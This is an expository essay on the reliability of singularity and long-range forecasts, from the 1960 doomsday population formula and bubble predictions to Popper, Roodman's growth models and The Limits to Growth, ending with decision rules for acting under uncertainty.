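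The first round covered four assets. The final version of *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009) reports that Brazil's main share index and the price of gold changed course within the predicted ranges. A European bond index had slowed just before the forecast, and cotton showed no clear change by May 2010. Two hits out of four would be stronger evidence if the group had defined success in advance, which it said it would ideally have done.

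The judgement on gold shows why a definition matters. The group reported on 3 May 2010 that gold priced in dollars had left its bubble. In the second round, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2010) listed gold futures priced in Swiss francs as a bubble on 12 May. Both diagnoses may be defensible, since the currencies moved differently, but a reader asking whether the gold bubble was over would have received conflicting answers nine days apart.

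The third round was much larger. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) identified 27 bubbles on 11 November 2010, using prices up to the day before, and forecast a range of end dates for each of 25. They later scored each forecast as 1, 0 or −1, a scale they called "somewhat subjective". At least 15 of the 25 forecasts received the best score and at least three the worst.

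This result is weaker than it looks, because at least 20 of the 25 assets had a major fall within three days of 10 November, the last day of data. Share indices in London, Hong Kong and New York fell together with corn and cotton, so the 15 successes are closer to one independent success than to 15. Many of the ranges also began before 10 November, so an immediate fall counted as a hit. Someone who predicted a general fall in prices that month would also have scored well. A fair test would compare the forecasts with a simple rule like this over many separate falls.

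Other researchers doubt that the fitted curve is reliable. *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions* (2010) argues that a stable best fit is very hard to find, because different constants can describe noisy prices about equally well. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law mode* (2010), which examined Hong Kong's Hang Seng index, points out that the pattern sometimes comes before a slow decline or even a further rise. *When Is Log-Periodic Power-Law Analysis Useful for Predicting Network Collapse?* (2026) found that in simulated collapses the method gives early and accurate dates if the data really contain the wave, but that the curve can also fit closely without one and give false confidence. The study recommends checking for several complete waves in the data before trusting the date.

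The same approach is now being tested at Axial Seamount, an undersea volcano about 500 kilometres off Oregon that erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. Researchers forecast the 2015 eruption seven months ahead, to within a year, from the swelling of the seafloor. Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025) report in *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* that later forecasts from that pattern were unreliable because the rate of swelling changed. Their own model has so far matched 109 geological events, all in hindsight. By 8 November 2026 they had sealed twelve forecasts, which they plan to release after the next eruption. Sealing the forecasts prevents anyone from altering them, but the team will set the exact criteria for success only after the eruption, which leaves some room for generous scoring.

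### What world history lacks

Failing slopes have several features that make even this mixed record possible:

| | Slopes and volcanoes | World population in 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier cases that ran to the end | dozens | none |
| Measurements | daily or more often | 24 estimates for 2,000 years |
| Time from forecast to singular date | usually days to months | 66 years |
| Effect of publishing the forecast | none on the rock | people may change their plans |

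Earlier cases matter most because an engineer can't work out from the equation alone whether a slope will break shortly before the singular date, long before it or not at all. The engineer learns this by comparing fitted dates with real collapses, and learns from false alarms how often an acceleration fades away. Humanity has only one population history, and in 1960 it included no example of what happens when hyperbolic growth nears its singular date.

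Frequent measurement helps because the last stretch of a hyperbola contains most of the information about the date of its singularity. An instrument that takes hourly readings can record many doublings of speed in the final days. Population estimates are made less often, and each doubling of the population since 1800 has taken decades.

Conditions have less time to change over a short horizon. Rain may disturb a slope within three weeks, but its rock will stay nearly the same. In the 66 years after the 1960 article, contraception, schooling and child survival all changed the population growth that the equation described. Birchenall's criticism of treating a passing pattern as a law therefore applies much less to forecasts made in the last week before a slope fails.

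Market forecasters have daily prices and many past crashes to study, and their horizons are short, but traders read forecasts. The mixed results of bubble forecasts suggest that plenty of data is not enough to forecast well when people keep changing how they behave.

### The record of long-range forecasts

Long-range forecasts can still be accurate. In 1958 the United Nations projected a world population of about 6.28 billion for 2000. The actual figure was 6.15 billion, so the projection was 2 percent too high, whereas the 1960 formula was 14 percent too high. A later UN projection, from 1968, was less accurate, at about 6.49 billion.

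Projections of the world total have been more accurate than those for individual countries. *Beyond Six Billion* (2000), a report of the US National Research Council edited by Bongaarts and Bulatao, compared past country projections with later estimates and found an average error of 4.8 percent after five years and 17 percent after thirty. In the world total, overestimates for some countries partly offset underestimates for others. Demographers also tended to underestimate how fast birth and death rates would fall, and these two errors shift the total in opposite directions. The world projections were therefore accurate partly by luck, but a method that counts births and deaths can also represent a slowdown in growth, unlike the hyperbola.

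A forecast should also beat a simple alternative. Population grew by about 2 percent a year in the 1960s, or about 60 million people a year at first. The table extends each of these constants from the actual population of 1960, in billions:

| Year | 1960 formula | Constant 2% growth | Constant 60 million a year | Actual population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.08 | 3.9 | 4.07 |
| 1987 | 4.72 | 5.18 | 4.6 | 5.05 |
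| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.72 | 5.4 | 6.15 |
| 2026 | 479 | 11.3 | 7.0 | 8.3 |

Constant percentage growth gives a closer forecast than the formula at every date, including the years when the formula seemed accurate. By 2026 a straight line is closest. Nobody in 1960 could have known which simple rule would forecast best, but the comparison shows how little the hyperbola's excellent fit to the past improved its forecasts.

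Technology costs allow a more systematic test, because there are many of them. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, collected cost histories for 66 technologies. They assumed that each cost falls by a constant percentage a year on average, with random shocks on top, and then made forecasts from each point in the past and compared them with what followed. If the shocks in different years are unrelated, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

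σ√(τ + τ²/m)

where σ is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of years of data. The term τ comes from future shocks, which partly cancel. The term τ²/m comes from misjudging the average rate, an error that builds up every year in the same direction. In multiples of σ, the typical error is:

| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 20 years of data |
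|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

With shocks of 10 percent a year and 20 years of data, a forecast 20 years ahead is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.9. Farmer and Lafond found that shocks in neighbouring years are related, which makes the errors larger. Once they accounted for this, their formula described the actual errors well.

Unlike a hyperbolic forecast, which breaks down at a particular date, an exponential forecast like this only becomes steadily less accurate. The large number of technologies also gives some protection against structural error. When a technology's trend broke, the failed forecast counted towards the average error, so the margins reflect how often such trends break. No one can measure how often trends break for world population, which has a single history. However, the technologies were not a random sample,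 because people mostly keep long records of successful products.

For most other subjects, nobody knows how good long forecasts are. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, a review for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for the results of forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found little to learn from. Many were too vague to judge. Others were precise, but the facts needed to check them were hard to find. Forecasters rarely said how confident they were, and there was usually no simple alternative forecast for comparison. This doesn't show that long forecasts are bad, but people who trust them usually have no track record to go on. The 1960 article did well by these standards because it gave a formula, a date and a margin of error, which also make its failure easy to measure.

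### Popper's argument about future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that one kind of long forecast is impossible however good the data are. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the argument runs as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No one can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore no one can predict the future course of history.

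The argument depends mainly on its second step. A forecaster who predicted a discovery in full would have to state it, and so would already have made it. Popper extended this to any scientific predictor, whether a person, a machine or a society of them, and argued that none can predict its own future results.

Popper ruled out only predictions of developments that depend on new knowledge. He accepted that economists, for example, can predict what will happen under stated conditions. But growth through invention depends on new knowledge, so his argument applies directly to Kremer's model and to forecasts of AI progress.

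One reply is that a forecaster can predict a total without predicting its parts. Engineers expected chips to keep doubling in density for decades without knowing which inventions would make this possible. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette defend the use of world totals similarly, though without mentioning Popper. They think breaking a population down by age and region can obscure the whole. They compare a population to a material under stress, where studying the sound of each tiny crack helps little in predicting when the material will break, but adding up all the sounds works much better.

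This reply shows that the second step of Popper's argument is too strong if it covers the pace of discovery as well as its content. But a total is predictable only if many small contributions average out, as the errors for individual countries did in the UN projections, and the kinds of contribution stay roughly the same. Population growth fails the second condition. Better fertilisers speed it up and better contraceptives slow it down, but both count the same in a model that only counts inventions. A forecaster in 1960 might therefore have predicted the pace of invention correctly and still got the direction of its effect on population growth wrong. The comparison with cracks is limited because every new crack weakens the material, while inventions can affect growth in either direction.

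Popper also distinguished laws from trends, a distinction that fits the 1960 forecast well. A law holds wherever its conditions are met, but a trend is only a fact about a particular time and place. Popper's example was population growth, which could continue for hundreds or thousands of years and then "change within a decade". The book containing this warning appeared three years before von Foerster's article, and population growth stopped accelerating within about a decade after the article.

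### Forecasts that change behaviour

People can also react to the forecast itself. Drivers who hear an official predict a petrol shortage may fill their tanks and cause one, and people who hear an official predict an epidemic may stay at home and prevent it. Such reactions might seem to make every public forecast about people unreliable.

The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that this doesn't follow. Suppose that farmers decide how much wheat to plant after reading a forecast of next year's price. A high forecast leads them to plant more, which lowers the price. If the forecast is p dollars a tonne, let the actual price be

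300 − 0.5p

A forecast of 250 dollars leads to a price of 175, and a forecast of 100 dollars leads to a price of 250, so announcing either one makes it wrong. But a forecast of 200 dollars leads to a price of exactly 200, so the forecaster can announce it and be right, even though everyone reacts to it.

Such a number exists under fairly general conditions. The outcome must lie within the same limited range as the forecast, here from 0 to 300 dollars, and it must change without jumps as the forecast changes. The outcome can't be below the forecast at the bottom of the range or above it at the top, so the two must be equal somewhere in the range. Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, for forecasts of several quantities at once. Herbert Simon published a similar argument about election forecasts the same year.

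The condition about jumps explains why warnings of disasters seem paradoxical. If people prevent a disaster whenever someone predicts it and allow it whenever no one does, a yes-or-no forecast will always be wrong, but a probability can be correct. Suppose the risk is 90 percent without a warning, and each percentage point of announced risk lowers the actual risk by 0.8 points. Announcing a risk of 50 percent then lowers the actual risk to 50 percent.

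The theorem shows only that a correct public forecast exists. To find it, the forecaster must know what would happen without any forecast and how people would respond to each possible one. An agricultural economist can learn this from many harvests, but nobody knows how a forecast of world population affects how many children couples have, and there is no series of similar forecasts to learn from.

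There may also be more than one correct forecast. If depositors expect a bank to survive, they leave their money in it and it survives, but if they expect it to fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. The forecaster therefore partly chooses the outcome. Similarly, traders who believe a public date for the end of a financial bubble will try to sell earlier, which may bring the end forward.

A curve fitted to past data doesn't account for how readers will react to the forecast, so the published forecast can be correct only if they ignore it or their reactions cancel out. The theorem covers only quantities with a limited range, so it doesn't apply to the 1960 forecast of an infinite population. The authors wanted readers to react and urged people to have fewer children, and birth rates did fall. But birth rates also fell in places where few people can have heard of the article, so it is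 unlikely to have been the main cause.

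## The argument that a singularity is a warning and not a prediction

When von Foerster and colleagues urged people to have fewer children, they treated infinite population as something to avoid. Later researchers have defended singular dates in a similar way. They accept that nothing will become infinite but think the infinity still reveals something about the future. Their argument has five steps:

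1. A quantity has followed a hyperbolic curve up to now.
2. If it stays on the curve, it will become infinite at t_s.
3. The number of people or goods in the world can't become infinite.
4. The quantity will therefore leave the curve before t_s.
5. The equation has no term for whatever will end the growth, so nobody can work out from it when or how the change will come, or what will follow.

The argument is valid, but people draw conclusions of very different strengths from it. The weakest is that the trend will end, a stronger one is that it will end by a certain date, and the strongest is that the whole system is unstable and may change violently.

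### Is the warning trivial?

Any growth on a finite planet must end. Economists know this as Stein's Law: if something can't go on forever, it will stop. *If something can’t go on forever, it will stop* (2025), a Crooked Timber review of a book by Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, applies the law to a shrinking population. Spears and Geruso point out that the world's population must eventually fall to zero if fertility stays below replacement forever. The reviewer expects people to take drastic action before there are too few of them to sustain civilisation. The science fiction writer Charlie Stross puts the minimum at 100 million. A population of 8 billion shrinking by 0.5 percent a year would take almost 900 years to fall that far, so the warning gives little reason to act now.

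Hyperbolic growth leaves much less time than exponential growth. Roodman quotes Solow's joke about the difference between a quantity that will eventually exceed any bound and one that will do so "before Christmas". If the 3 billion people of 1960 had increased by a constant 2 percent a year, they would have reached one person per square metre of land in about 2500. On the 1960 hyperbolic curve, population reaches that density about ten hours before the singular date in 2026.

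A known limit on growth gives an earlier date by which a quantity must leave its hyperbolic curve. On the curve N = K/(t_s − t)^k, the growth rate with T years left is k/T, so if growth can never exceed a rate r, the quantity must leave the curve at least k/r years before t_s. For world output, Roodman's estimates give a k of about 1.8 and a median singular date of 2047. Output must therefore leave that path by about 2029 if it can't grow by more than 10 percent a year, or by about 2040 if the limit is 25 percent.

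The conclusion that a trend will end by a certain date is therefore not trivial. But the date is only as reliable as the fit, and it is the latest date at which the trend could end. Bellina and colleagues point out that simple growth equations contain no limiting factors, such as scarce resources. They consider the singular date "practically unrelated" to when such factors will slow growth.

A very small change can also be enough to leave the curve. The 1960 formula gave a world population of 7 billion in 2000, growing at 3.8 percent a year. If growth had stayed at that rate, there would have been about 19 billion people in 2026 instead of the formula's 479 billion. Population would have left the curve in time, as the argument requires, but few people would have thought the danger had passed. World output could leave its curve in the same way, by continuing to grow at 3 percent a year.

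### Why a violent end does not follow

To know whether the end will be violent, we have to know what stops the growth. Suppose that the feedback weakens steadily as a population approaches a maximum M:

dN/dt = (N²/C)(1 − N/M)

While N is far below M, the bracket is close to 1 and the population follows a hyperbola. With C = 180 billion person-years and M = 10 billion, the growth rate peaks at 1.4 percent a year when the population reaches 5 billion. Growth then slows, and the population levels off at 10 billion without falling. A forecaster with only the early data could fit a singular date to them, but would be wrong to expect a catastrophe.

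Other equations with a similar early history end in a crash, so the fitted curve alone doesn't support the strongest conclusion. That requires separate evidence about how the system works.

### Growth that can turn into collapse

Roodman offers such evidence from economic theory. He takes the infinity as a sign that the human system tends to diverge, either upwards or downwards, instead of settling into steady growth. His model economy is unstable in the mathematical sense that a small push away from its starting state grows over time. In two simulations, he starts population at 1 and sets technology, capital and skills each to 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first economy stagnates for a long time and then explodes. The second, which starts with only 0.3 percent less technology, capital and skills, sinks into permanent poverty.

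This instability is hard to avoid in a model where output feeds back into every input. For a constant level of output to be stable in Roodman's example, each doubling of technology would have to reduce the further advance that a given sum could buy to less than 1/512 of its previous size. Using a method from Bloom and colleagues, Roodman estimates from US data that it falls only to about 1/8. Growth at a constant percentage rate is also generally impossible in the model. Growth rates typically either rise without limit or fall until the inputs are just wearing out.

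Roodman then adds natural resources, R, which renew themselves slowly while production uses them up:

dR/dt = 0.001R − 0.01Y

Here Y is output. As long as output is less than a tenth of the resource stock, the stock grows by at most 0.1 percent a year. Resources have a small weight in production, so this adds no more than 0.01 percent a year to output, but over such a long period it makes the explosion come about 1,000 years earlier. Once output takes off, it uses resources much faster than they renew. The stock plunges, and output falls to zero with it.

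In this version, the same feedback first produces an explosion and then a collapse. Roodman concludes that a model of accelerating growth need not contain an infinity, so the infinity in a simpler version is no reason to reject all such models. This is sound, but he chose the constants for illustration, so the simulation doesn't show how likely a collapse is. The model also assumes that people keep using the same amount of resources per unit of output as the stock runs out. Roodman hopes the scenario is unrealistic, partly because people change their behaviour when circumstances change.

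### Does the instability belong to the equation?

A modeller can create or remove an infinity by changing the form of an equation. Roodman notes that in Lee's 1988 model, population and technology can grow ever faster without becoming infinite at any date. Kremer's version made a singularity possible again. Bellina and colleagues model both world population and US patents with one general theory, in which new things arise from combinations of existing ones. Their equation for population has a singularity, but the one for patents gives exponential growth.

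Roodman accepts that real economies grow in finite steps and that output will not become infinite, but he replies that it could still become "stupendously big". This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that removing the infinity removes the problem. It also means the reason for concern is the feedback from output to growth, whether or not the equation has a singular date. The infinity gives no additional reason to believe that this feedback will continue.

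Roodman objects that Solow's model yields steady growth only because Solow assumed steady progress in technology. Much the same objection applies to Roodman's own models, which diverge because he lets output affect every input. His assumption is more plausible over thousands of years, but Solow's fits the recent record better. US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at a fairly constant rate. Roodman suggests that this steadiness may be only a pause of a century or two. He may be right, but a pause that long could outlast any plan people make today.

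### An abrupt change of regime

Johansen and Sornette go further than Roodman and date the change. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, they compare the singularity to the critical point at which a material changes phase, and expect an abrupt shift to a new regime around 2052. They also argue that familiar kinds of innovation cannot prevent it, because innovation drives the acceleration.

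Population growth peaked in the late 1960s, more than 80 years before Johansen and Sornette's date and almost 60 before the one in the 1960 article. They reply to this objection that friction and finite size always round off a singularity in nature. For example, a coin spinning on a table turns faster and faster as it settles, and in the ideal equations it makes infinitely many turns in a finite time. A real coin speeds up too, until air and friction stop it. They therefore take the slowdown since 1970 as a sign that humanity has already entered the transition, and note that the 80-year gap is only about 4 percent of the 2,000 years in their data.

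That percentage depends on where the data begin. If we start in 1700, around when Yakovenko finds fast hyperbolic growth began, the same 80 years make up 23 percent of the period. A spinning coin keeps accelerating until just before it stops, whereas population growth had been slowing for more than three decades when Johansen and Sornette published their date for the singularity.

The change was also mostly peaceful. Growth slowed because couples had fewer children, not because famine or war killed more people. Some governments forced people to have smaller families, but births also fell in countries that used no force. World population therefore counts against the claim that hyperbolic growth must end violently. A creeping slope, by contrast, can follow the same equation and end in a landslide, because each crack weakens the rock further. The outcomes differ because the mechanisms differ,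 and the fitted curve doesn't include the mechanism.

### A warning that fits every outcome

Johansen and Sornette describe several possible futures around the singular date, including a severe recession as people exhaust the Earth and a world in which rich communities live behind fortifications. But they also consider a smooth change to an economy in balance with nature, a society that values knowledge above material wealth, and the settlement of other planets, with a new singularity centuries later. Bellina and colleagues quote the economist Roger Koppl and colleagues, who similarly write that a technological singularity "could be heaven, hell, or something else altogether".

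A warning that allows for all these outcomes can hardly be proved wrong, and it is easy to match with some event afterwards. One earlier fit to income per person gave a singular date of 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, but Bellina and colleagues consider this a coincidence.

The more precise parts of such forecasts can fail. Johansen and Sornette calculated that the Dow Jones index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024, a few years late. We can use this delay to judge their curve, but not to judge whether an era will end around 2052.

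Even a claim of general instability becomes testable if its supporters attach probabilities to it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 90 percent chance that world output will grow by an average of 1 to 4 percent a year over the next fifty years. Another, who thinks the system is unstable, gives only a 50 percent chance. If growth stays within the range, the first forecaster gave that result 1.8 times as much probability as the second did. If growth leaves the range in either direction, the second gave that result five times as much probability as the first did. The test is fair, but it takes fifty years and produces a single result.

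### What von Foerster meant

Rocha, who knew von Foerster, defends the 1960 article but not its curve. Rocha calls the article "tongue-in-cheek" and says it was meant to show that extending past trends can't predict the future of a society that adapts, and to persuade people to act on population growth before the planet's limited resources curbed it.

The second aim is plain in the article. Von Foerster and colleagues hoped to "add some fuel to the heated controversy" about population control. They mocked the optimists who welcomed growth, and wrote that these people must secretly hope for something to stop the "race to self-destruction".

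The evidence for the first aim is weaker. Von Foerster was interested in self-organising systems and attended a symposium on them in 1959, which makes the aim plausible. But the article never states that extrapolation fails for such systems, and von Foerster and his co-authors defended their extrapolation with apparent confidence. Rocha also writes that von Foerster expected social, biological or ecological limits to develop into a control on population, whereas the article describes a control that people would have to build, with extraordinary difficulty. Rocha's account of their conversations is valuable, but they took place decades later, when von Foerster knew that growth had slowed. When the article appeared, TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* presented von Foerster as the latest person to "cry extinction of the human race", and called the equations "earnest and scholarly".

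The two aims also conflict. If the past is no guide to a society that regulates itself, the hyperbola can't show that population would have grown dangerously without a campaign to stop it. A reader in 1960 had a simpler reason for concern. The population was growing by about 2 percent a year, and at that rate 3 billion people would become 12 billion in seventy years. This calculation also assumes that a trend continues, but it doesn't require the growth rate to rise, and its result might be a problem even though it is finite.

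### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 bestseller by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, gave the best-known warning from a mathematical model of the world. Its computer model, World3, includes the limits that the 1960 equation left out. It links population, food, industry, resources and pollution, and many of the links act after a delay. Pollution, for example, takes time to do harm, so industry can grow past the level that the planet can sustain before anyone feels the full effect. Modellers call this overshoot, and a decline follows it.

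Like the 1960 article, the book made a conditional claim. Food production, industrial output and finally population would decline before 2100 if the world kept pursuing economic growth. The book warned readers not to take its graphs as exact predictions for particular years. The graphs were meant to show how the system tended to behave, for example whether it would level off or overshoot and collapse. The book presented twelve scenarios with different assumptions. In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in policy, industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s, according to the website Resilience.

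These dates have made the book's warning easier to check than a general claim of instability. Graham Turner compared the scenarios with later data and found that the world was closest to one that ended in collapse. Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in *Update to limits to growth* with four scenarios from a newer version of the model. Two fitted best. One assumes twice the original resources and ends in a sharp decline caused by pollution. The other assumes very rapid technological progress and leads to a moderate decline. As with the logistic curve and the hyperbola, Herrington couldn't tell from decades of close agreement which was closer to reality, because the two scenarios separate clearly only after 2020.

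Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the model's constants to match newer data. They report that the model still showed overshoot and collapse within about a decade, though most peaks were higher and came a few years later. The largest changes were to the lifetime of industrial equipment, the delay before pollution does harm and the time needed to develop land for cities and industry. The new fit reduces only parameter error, because the equations that produce the collapse are unchanged.

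The newest comparison goes against the refitted model. According to *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?*, the model's curve for industrial output implied a marked slump by 2025 at the latest, but motor vehicle production didn't slump. Cars and lorries are only one part of industry, and the slump may be late. But if each missed date is only replaced by a later one, the warning becomes as hard to test as Johansen and Sornette's.

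*The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that researchers have checked the scenarios' accuracy but overlooked the value judgements in their design. The modellers decided which policies to try and what counted as a good outcome, and comparing the scenarios with data cannot show whether those choices were right.

World3 still gives a more useful warning than a fitted hyperbola because its projected collapse depends on specific assumptions, such as how fast pollution builds up. Skeptics can check those assumptions against measurements, and people who accept the warning can see which quantities to change.

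### Acting on a warning without a forecast

People often have to decide before they have a reliable forecast. *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* calls forecasting "on the one hand impossible, on the other hand indispensable", because all data come from the past and all action concerns the future. But a decision may require much less than a full forecast. The usual rule is to act if

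probability of the loss × loss prevented > cost of acting

Suppose that evacuating a village below an unstable slope costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $50 million if the slope collapsed. Evacuation is worth its cost if the probability of collapse is above 1/50, or 2 percent. At 5 percent it prevents an expected loss of $2.5 million, but at 1 percent only $0.5 million. If evacuation would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 4 percent.

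The rule explains why a sensible warning system can produce many false alarms. At Veslemannen, the slope collapsed after the last of 16 red alarms. With the costs in this example, 16 evacuations would cost $16 million and prevent a loss of $50 million. The villagers would be right to leave each time, even though the slope held after the first 15 alarms.

Some measures make the loss less likely instead of reducing the damage. They are worth taking if the fall in probability times the loss exceeds the cost. Lowering the chance of a $50 million loss from 10 to 8 percent is worth up to $1 million. Roodman likewise concludes from his models that citizens and funders should try to make bad futures less likely and good ones more likely.

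A fitted singular date doesn't provide the probability that the rule requires. If experts' estimates for the slope range from 0.5 to 10 percent, the break-even point of 2 percent lies inside the range. Giving the two extremes equal weight produces an average of 5.25 percent, which favours evacuation, but the result depends on the choice of weights. Readers of official population projections face a similar problem, since they usually have to choose among several alternatives. *The Social and Political Context of Population Forecasting* remarks that a reader who picks the projection with the most welcome numbers might as well choose among random numbers.

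Comparing only the worst cases avoids the need for probabilities, but it can justify evacuating the village when the risk is negligible. Evacuating costs at most $1 million and staying could lose $50 million, so the village would evacuate even if the chance of a collapse were one in a billion and the expected loss were five cents. Treating the possible loss as infinite has the same problem, since any probability above zero would then justify any expense.

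More information is often worth paying for. At a 2 percent chance of collapse, evacuating and staying both have an expected cost of $1 million. If instruments could show in time whether the slope would collapse, the village would evacuate only when necessary, at an expected cost of $20,000, so the instruments would be worth up to $980,000. Information is most valuable near the break-even point, where people are least sure what to do. Waiting for it makes sense only if there will still be enough time to act.

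When a warning of instability covers both explosive growth and collapse, a measure that helps in one case may do harm in the other. Suppose a measure would save $50 million if growth exploded but add $50 million to the damage if the economy collapsed. If both are equally likely, its expected benefit is zero, however unstable the system is. But a measure that would prevent a $20 million loss in either case is worth up to $2 million if the explosion and the collapse each have a 5 percent probability.

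Some measures are worth taking even if the danger is not real. The woman from Nova Scotia who wrote to von Foerster in 1960 wanted to decide for herself how many children to have, and giving her that choice would have been a benefit whatever happened to world population. But heavy taxes on families with more than two children would have burdened those families to prevent a loss that might never have happened. To justify the taxes, a government would have needed a good estimate of how population would grow without them, and the 1960 curve could not provide one.
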